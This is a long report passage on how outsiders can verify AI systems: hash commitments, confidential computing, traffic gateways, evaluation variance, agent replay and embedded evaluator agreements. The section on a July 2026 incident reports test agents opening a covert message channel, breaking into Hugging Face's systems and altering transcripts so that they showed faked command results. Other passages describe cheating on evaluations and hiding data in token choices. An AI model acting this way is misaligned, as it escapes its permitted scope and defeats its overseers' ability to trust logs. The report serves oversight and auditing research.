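If the developer commits to its record by publishing only a hash, nobody can recover the text from the hash directly, but an auditor could hash likely texts until one matches. Cankaya and colleagues examine this risk for a chatbot that sends its reply one token at a time. If each hash covers one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, an auditor could hash the whole vocabulary and look up every token in the reply.

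Longer passages are harder to guess. As a worst case, Cankaya and colleagues assume a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, as some Bitcoin-mining machines do. It could try every three-token sequence in 40 seconds, but four-token sequences would take about three months. Real text is more predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow at each point, the chip could try every six-token phrase in under an hour and a half. Ten-token phrases would take more than 100 million years, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message. The developer can also add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, which makes guessing useless even for short texts.

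A commitment doesn't show that the record was true or complete to begin with. To find false entries, somebody has to replay a sample on a machine that the auditor trusts, but the developer won't send its weights unless it trusts the machine too.

### Confidential computing

Some chips have protected areas that can run a program on encrypted data without letting the machine's operator read that data. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. This technology, known as confidential computing, lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and prevents the developer from seeing or altering the test.

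*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies this to a model with secret weights. An auditing program runs a benchmark on the model inside a protected machine and produces a certificate linking the score to a hash of the weights. Later, the public server hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its attestation. The server's code is open source, so customers can confirm that it hashes the weights it uses. If the two hashes match, customers know the public service is running the audited model.

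The extra work can be small. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and uses one hardware signature to cover a whole batch of requests from different parties. Each party can check its own part without learning what the others sent. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's version adds under 7 percent overhead for inference on an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero on a 70-billion-parameter model.

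*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) disagrees, calling it impractical to run whole fine-tuning or inference pipelines for large models this way because memory is limited and processing slows down. For inference, the commercial evidence favours the more optimistic view. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already runs a language model service inside protected machines and publishes a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and hidden instructions. The survey's figures don't cover training, where the doubts about memory and speed are harder to dismiss.

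Security is the bigger problem. The survey notes that chip makers have kept the overhead low partly by giving up protection against physical attacks. This may be acceptable to a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards and only wants to keep its data from the company's software and staff. An auditor has less reason to trust the guards, because the developer under investigation may own the building or have close ties to its owner.

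*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Engineers often can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Trials with AI developers have been small so far. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Brundage and colleagues mention evaluations of a small language model in which both sides kept their information secret, and list doing this at scale as a research priority.

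### Clusters under joint control

The auditor could instead run the replay on a separate cluster that both sides guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the auditor supply and operate the computers, so the developer can't rig them. The developer would allow weights and user data into the room but let only a short verdict out. To enforce this, it would search people as they leave, watch the screens and block radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure around the whole cluster.

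A pass-or-fail test reveals at most one bit of information, so a thousand tests would reveal at most 125 bytes, while a large model takes up a terabyte or more. However, human auditors often need to see intermediate results to decide what to test next, and each result reveals a little more. The paper suggests that AI auditors might eventually do this, because both sides could wipe the AIs' memory afterwards.

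Exact replay makes the arrangement harder. To reproduce identical bits, the cluster usually needs the same type of chip that the developer used, and a rival government might suspect that the chip's maker had built in a secret flaw. The auditor could rerun the work on other chips and accept approximate agreement. It could also emulate the developer's chip on trusted processors, but one expert whom the RAND researchers interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, which limits emulation to very small samples. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

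### Hashing a data centre's traffic

Replaying what the developer declares can't reveal work that it left out of the record. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre:

1. The data centre decrypts incoming traffic as usual, and the packets pass through the gateway on their way to the GPUs. Replies pass through it on the way out.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's address information where the developer could hide a message. The new values come from an electronic coin flip, in which each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's and the device combines the two.
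3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything on that fibre, so the developer can confirm that nothing else gets out.

The auditor later picks hashes at random. For each one, the developer must supply the matching text to a secure facility, which replays the computation. The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as spot checks of training steps. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, because each can watch the other's equipment through the splitters.

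Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, a year's hashes would take up at most 200 petabytes and the text 1,260 petabytes. Drives for the text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. The estimate is based on each token being sent in its own message of about 200 bytes, so most of the space for the text would be taken up by message overhead.

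The biggest remaining loophole is in the replies. With an approximate replay, a dishonest developer could choose among the tokens that fall within the tolerance and hide about 0.1 bits in each one. At full load, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would close this loophole. Faking hardware failures to send signals could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

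The gateway is still a design, although its main components exist. It also depends on guards and inspections to rule out other connections, and it can't detect secret work whose results never leave the building.

Full observability also puts privacy at risk. The developer has to keep every conversation for as long as the auditor may ask for it, even if the developer would otherwise have deleted the text after a month. A thief could steal those conversations, or a court could order the developer to hand them over, whether or not an auditor ever reads them.

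### Combining the methods

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four questions. A strong answer to one can't make up for a weak answer to another, because a developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest.

| Question | Technical methods | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Replay of random samples on a trusted cluster, or records signed by the chips | Tests for code and data designed to fool a replay |
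| Does the work follow the rules? | Evaluations on protected chips or a trusted cluster | Secure hardware, and evaluations that measure the right things |
| Did known data centres do anything else? | Network taps and power meters | A way to tell from the measurements what the chips were doing |
| Are there hidden data centres? | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | A way to locate the chips already sold |

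The paper groups the possible methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions, so one can catch what another misses. For example, a developer needs engineers to tamper with its chips, and any of them might report it.

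Its appendix on partial re-execution explains why a matching replay may not be enough. A replay can show that the declared program produces the declared result, but the developer may have obtained that result in another way. For example, the replay would still match if the developer submitted a "training" program that ignores the text and copies finished weights from a file disguised as data. An auditor can make this harder by using the memory test described earlier, requiring random starting weights and a random order of training text, and examining the code. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text during training. It is also unclear which combination of tests would rule out every fake.

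A developer could also claim to have run the same job more times than it did, to hide chip time spent on something else. Power meters alone wouldn't detect this, because the chips were busy either way. The auditor has to look for duplicate jobs and ask why the developer didn't reuse the earlier results.

Some of the methods conflict. Taps between servers can't read traffic that confidential computing has encrypted, unless the developer shares the keys with a device it supervises. The taps also collect far too much data to keep, since a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. They would have to store random samples or analyse the traffic as it passes. The gateway avoids most of this volume by monitoring only the data centre's outside connections.

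Most of the hard problems are in security, since the paper's remedies for unrepeatable inference are fairly simple. The paper discusses whistleblower programmes and interviews usable at short notice, but predicts that cheats could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and smaller violations could escape several of the methods.

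### Numbers without an explanation

Suppose an auditor gets past all these obstacles and can see every internal value of a model as it refuses a dangerous request. In the hypothetical model, that is 1.6 million layer outputs per token. The auditor may learn that value 7,012 in layer 40 is 3.1, but not what it represents. The model might have refused because the request was dangerous, or because the wording resembled a safety test. The values differ between the two cases, but the auditor can't tell which case they indicate because nobody has labelled them.

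A replay is more useful here than a stored log because the auditor can change something and run the model again. If the model stops refusing a prompt when the auditor alters one group of values, those values probably contribute to the refusal. But the same values may do something else in another context, so the auditor still needs a theory of what they do and many more experiments to test it.

Behavioural tests have similar limits. Scher and Thiergart warn that, because the science of evaluations is still young, many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems. Complete access gives researchers better evidence for an explanation, but requiring developers to provide that access can't guarantee that anyone will find an explanation.

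### What remains of the secrecy premise

Full recording exposes secrets when developers must publish their logs or hand them over. Letting developers keep the logs, commit to them and reveal selected parts inside a protected machine mostly avoids this problem, but still requires them to hold more of their users' data for longer.

The second kind of rule works less well the more the two sides distrust each other. A national auditor that trusts the chip's maker and the data centre's operator can already use attestation to confirm which model a service is running without seeing its weights. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove the need to trust the chip. Rival governments can't rely on either company, and the clusters and gateways they would need don't exist yet, so the premise still holds for them.

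No one has yet tested the prediction that developers would admit fewer outsiders. Developers could still cite secrecy to keep auditors out, but secrecy is now a weak reason to refuse checks on which model a service runs.

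## Repeating evaluations and reconstructing what agents did

An auditor who knows exactly which model a service runs may not know whether the model's published score was a fluke. Checking this requires new runs of the evaluation, because replaying the original run only reproduces its score. Agents are harder to study because part of each run takes place on other people's websites, so investigators usually have to reconstruct what happened from records.

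### How far a test score can move

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding alone can change a score. They switched off random sampling and gave four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the same tests under 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in three number formats. FP32 stores 23 binary digits of a number's fraction, FP16 stores 10, and BF16, the format developers commonly use, stores 7. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for two of the models.

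| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 is so high partly because AIME'24, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The reasoning model also writes very long answers, which give a rounding difference more chances to change a word. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent under one setup, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent under another, which made "have" the more likely word. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of its BF16 answers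 differed in at least one place across setups, but its accuracy varied by only about a point.

With FP32, only 2.2 percent of the MATH500 answers differed, but the calculation takes twice the memory and twice the time. Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote a version that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32. They recommend FP32 mainly to researchers who can run a test only once. They advise everyone else to turn on random sampling, run the test many times, and report the average with error bars. When they did this for the reasoning model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of the average score across six setups was 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup and 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 was no steadier than BF16.

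Some choices in the test software can affect scores far more than rounding does. Verma ran a model on the same school mathematics problems with two limits on answer length. It scored 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. In another experiment, Verma kept the generated text fixed and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer, and the score ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. An exact replay would reproduce the 0.08 percent score without showing that the limit was too low.

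### One exact replay or ten new runs

Agents also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works. They paired each model with two different programs for giving it tools and ran every configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and switching off random sampling didn't remove the gap. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agent might try a different repair.

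One of these agents solved 31.4 percent of the problems on average. Its ten scores ranged from 28.8 to 32.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If the ten runs are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for its average score is

31.4 ± 2.26 × (1.0 / √10) = 31.4 ± 0.7, or 30.7 to 32.1 percent,

where 2.26 is the standard multiplier for ten measurements.

Suppose the developer claims that the agent solves more than 30 percent of these problems, and publishes the run that scored 32.4. An auditor who replays that run exactly gets 32.4 again. If the developer had published the worst run, an exact replay would have returned 28.8 and made a true claim look false. The ten new runs support the claim, because the whole interval is above 30. They also show that 32.4 was a lucky result. The auditor can do these runs without the developer's seeds, kernels or batch sizes.

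An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the runs included. If all ten used the same serving program, it leaves out the effect of changing programs, and a survey that Verma cites found one reasoning model's score moving by 16.6 points across five of them. The interval above also applies only to those 500 problems. For a claim about software problems in general, the choice of problems is another source of chance, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two:

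variance of the score = (B + W / R) / N

N is the number of problems and R the number of runs on each. B measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for the agent, and W measures how unpredictable the agent is on a single problem. For the agent above, W is roughly 0.05 and B roughly 0.165, which gives these margins:

| Problems | Runs of each | Total attempts | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
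| 500 | 1 | 500 | ± 4.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | ± 3.6 |
| 500 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ± 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ± 2.9 |

Testing 1,000 problems once is therefore better evidence for the general claim than testing 500 problems ten times, and it takes a fifth as many attempts. Exact replays don't appear in the formula because they add neither new problems nor new attempts.

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the test. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 of 512 in another, a difference of just over one percentage point. The agent never solved 83 of the 128 tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 had mixed results. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, found more variation in a frontier model. In its tests, which included three runs of GPT-6 Astra,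 scores from independent runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.4 points, so a two-point lead based on one run each means little. About a third of the variance came from judging the same finished programs again, though that share is very uncertain with so few runs.

Repeating an evaluation doesn't resolve disagreements about how to score it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Two auditors with identical transcripts could report different scores if one counts a cheated task as a failure and the other excludes it.

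### When the outside world changes

Suppose an agent looks for the cheapest flight to Oslo. On Monday the airline's website shows a fare of €120, and the agent books it. On Tuesday an auditor reruns the agent with the same weights, seed, kernels and batch size, but the fare is now €135. Once the page loads, the model's input differs from Monday's, so its output may differ too, even though every part of the computation is deterministic. The agent may also have changed the world during Monday's run, for instance by buying the last seat.

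An agent's results can vary between runs even when its environment is reset. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software that it restores to the same starting state before each run, yet one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. Repeating a run exactly requires a deterministic model as well as a fixed environment.

Engineers have long handled this in ordinary software by record-and-replay. They log every input that could differ next time, such as the clock or a network message, and feed the logged values back in at the same points. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, applies the method to agents with a tool called agrepl:

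1. A proxy program sits between the agent and the network and records every request the agent sends and every response it gets.
2. For the replay, agrepl cuts the agent off from the network completely.
3. When the agent makes a request, agrepl computes a key from it, looks the key up in the recording and returns the stored response.

Mudasiru ran 250 replays of recordings from five kinds of task and reports a fidelity of 1.0. The typical step took 98.3 percent less time than in the original run. If the agent uses a model over the internet, the proxy also records the model's replies and serves them back during replay, as it does with web pages. The replay then shows what the agent's software did with those replies, but it cannot test whether the model would write them again.

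The method fails when somebody changes the agent. If a new model checks a second airline that the old one never visited, the recording contains no response to return. Even a change in the order of requests can cause errors. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes an insurance agent that reads a policy and a submission. If the old version requested the submission first and the new version requests the policy first, a replay that returns responses in their recorded order gives it the wrong document. Matching responses to requests by content, as agrepl does, fixes the ordering problem but cannot supply a response that was never recorded.

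During a replay, an agent may make a request that has no match in the recording. *NovaFabric* (2026) stops by default and reports where the run diverged. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) counts a replay as valid only if the recording covers everything that the changed decision depends on. A simulator can answer new requests, and an agent needs one if it reboots a machine and then checks whether the machine works. But *Agentic Behavior Engineering* warns that the simulator may miss the same problems as the software that grades the agent, so engineers should confirm any improvement with a small live trial. Record-and-replay is therefore good for finding out why an old run went wrong and for testing changes that leave the agent's actions roughly the same, but it cannot show how a very different model would have behaved.

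### A small world that stays fixed

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) avoids the missing responses by preparing the agent's whole environment in advance. The framework, TRACE, runs a model inside an open-source program the researcher controls. It logs the full text sent to the model at each step and every tool call, file change and use of stored memories about the user. It also records the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, since a provider may change the model behind a name.

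Hagar used TRACE to test whether a memory about the user changes which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections under ten memory conditions, with ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 3,000 runs. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, and the model could open only those. With a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media, the models cited an article containing misinformation 6.3 percentage points more often (95 percent interval 2.7 to 10.0). Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such an article in 54 percent of its answers, up from 24 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 6 to 20 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell slightly, and the three OpenAI models never cited such an article.

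All six models are closed, and Hagar had neither their weights nor any way to replay a reply. The comparison works because each run with a memory is paired with a run without one, using the same model, question and article order, and because there are enough pairs for chance differences to average out. The result applies to the models inside Hagar's program, not to the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude, which have their own instructions and tools.

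### The records of the Hugging Face incident

Unlike researchers, who can design a test to produce good records, people investigating an incident have to use whatever records exist. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

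Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what OpenAI gave them and how reliable they think it was. They never had direct access to OpenAI's computers, but they could ask for more data and several times received it.

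| Evidence | How OpenAI selected it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which make up over 70,000 messages and files | Every entry with the prefix that the agents used for messages | Messages sent by other routes |
| About 285 transcripts, for the first two visits | A search for signs of the break-in | Agents that used the board without attacking anyone |
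| 1,196 transcripts, for the third visit, some of them in the first set too | A search for the board's name in transcripts from July 7 to 13 | Agents that never touched the board, and missing stretches in most transcripts |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Staff who were investigating the incident | OpenAI's own inquiry was unfinished |

The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, contained each agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. One set was chosen for signs of the attack, so it could not be used to estimate what share of agents joined in. The other came from a later search that selected agents because they had used the board, whatever they did there, and it showed that roughly 700 of about 1,200 took part. That proportion cannot be generalized to the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched on the same tasks.

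To test whether the second search had missed anyone important, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, though they had a record of only a bit over 90 percent of it because parts of many transcripts were missing. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, a sample of that size could show only, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about 3 percent came from agents not in the transcripts. The sample also covered only the board. For other routes through the software store, the investigators relied on OpenAI's estimate that the board carried at least 95 percent of the traffic, which seemed right to them but which they didn't check carefully.

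A person would need about 40 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens, and many transcripts were several million tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. One agent missed a large part of the data behind a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to protect other agents, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

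The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent, contained results altered this way. The ones that the investigators found were obvious tests. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases. Record-and-replay would not have detected this, because the model did receive "SPOOFTEST", so a replay that served the recorded result would match the record. An auditor could detect it by rerunning the logged command on a clean machine, which would print "REAL", or by keeping a second log that the agents couldn't reach.

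### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues could determine which models took part, how many agents were involved, the rough order of events, and the reasons the agents gave in their chains of thought. Several of these findings draw on both messages on the board and the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, which can confirm each other. The order of events is less precise because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed these times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They never found out why many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

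Other facts come only from OpenAI. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI described the main model as a pre-release model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it described the model as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could see from the transcripts that this model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, but not how OpenAI had trained it or what it was for. OpenAI also published its own technical report and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, help validate its account. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen that report when they published theirs and didn't check its claims, so neither account independently confirms the other.

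The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or anything after July 13, when the agents had not yet finished breaking into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

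Within those limits, outsiders successfully studied a large parallel system without replaying it. About 1,200 agents ran at once and nobody could have repeated the episode, but three people with a great deal of computing power still worked out most of what happened in six days. That counts against the strongest argument for strict rules, which is that outsiders can learn nothing reliable from a system they cannot repeat. It doesn't show that records are unnecessary, because the investigation depended entirely on detailed logs that OpenAI happened to have kept. It was weakest where those logs were missing, altered or chosen by somebody else.

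Exact replay would have let investigators check whether the main model wrote the recorded words, but it would not have explained why the agents joined the attack, since an identical rerun has an identical outcome. To investigate why, they could take an agent's transcript up to the moment it joined and have the model continue it 100 times with the message that invited it and 100 times without, using different seeds. If the agent joins in 80 of the runs with the message and 10 of the runs without it, the invitation mattered. This experiment requires permission to run the model but not bit-for-bit reproducibility. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

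## What auditors are given and what the law requires

Even with determinism, the Hugging Face investigators couldn't have run the model, because OpenAI had withheld it. Later agreements between developers and evaluators suggest that lack of access is a typical problem.

### Four levels of assurance

In a January 2026 report led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage and colleagues describe what auditors would need to reach conclusions of different strength. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party uses deep but secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

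Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might approve the public chatbot and never see an internal version with broader permissions. The company might also loosen a filter a week after the audit, or secure its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly protected.

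The report grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The costs in the table are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
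| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and interviews with staff | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or with the supply of chips | Several million dollars a year |
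| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a rival government. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

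The report gives three reasons why the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible. The hardest problem is completeness, because an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, even though an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Auditors would also need to monitor systems that change every few days, and the access this requires would expose more of the company's secrets. The report suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments begin soon.

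Several contributors to the report work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. They also know better than most people what assessors are given in practice.

### Reproducible audits of unrepeatable systems

Brundage and colleagues want the audit, not the model, to be reproducible. Auditors should record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. Auditors should also fix their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so that they can't choose a convenient standard afterwards.

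For example, suppose an auditor decides in advance to send a model 500 dangerous requests, three times each, and to fail it if more than 2 percent of the replies are harmful. The auditor finds that 1.2 percent are harmful, and a second auditor following the same plan finds 1.5 percent. The model passes both times, so the audit has been reproduced, even if no two of the 3,000 replies are identical.

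At AAL-2, auditors also repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described. They use statistical signatures to check that the public service runs the model they audited. Both checks are approximate, so a company that cheats carefully may pass them.

Exact replay becomes useful at AAL-3, where the auditor gets computing records with cryptographic evidence of their origin, such as a proof of training. The more reliable practical schemes for producing such evidence depend on deterministic training. Determinism could therefore help auditors reach the higher levels, though the report doesn't require it for any of them.

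Checking 300 random training steps by replay would also add about $3 million to the cost of an audit, at the prices assumed earlier for a frontier run. That is three times the starting price of a whole AAL-2 audit.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the company's partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is in charge of the work. The evaluators will test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models act as their developers intend.

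Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, and will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. If Anthropic delivers this, the evaluators will have much of what AAL-2 calls for and some of what AAL-3 does. But the company acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its announcement therefore leaves open whether Accenture can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, which is the question that matters most to the public.

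According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. At the report's minimum price, $200 million would buy about 200 AAL-2 audits, although the companies want to build the field as a whole, and Accenture may work for other developers too.

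On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They said evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies or answer to them, have other significant business with them, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

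ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name further evaluators. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would fund its own work. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

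METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of an unpaid arrangement. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR had to approve the final text. The assessment covered only whether the model could speed up AI research. METR said it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows the goals and limits its developers intended.

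### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that they are a useful start but don't meet Altman's promise.

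Two of the assessors published their own accounts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
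|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's monitors missed | Samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
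| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, and safety documents |

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

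METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI says in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. In October, METR had said that independent experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

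Transluce is the most open about its terms. It takes no money from OpenAI, which pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also controls the text of its report, with two restrictions:

- OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
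- It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The second restriction is serious because the Hugging Face attack mostly involved an internal model. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, the committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. The restriction also limits reproducibility as Brundage and colleagues define it, since a second auditor would need the complete report to repeat the work.

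Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

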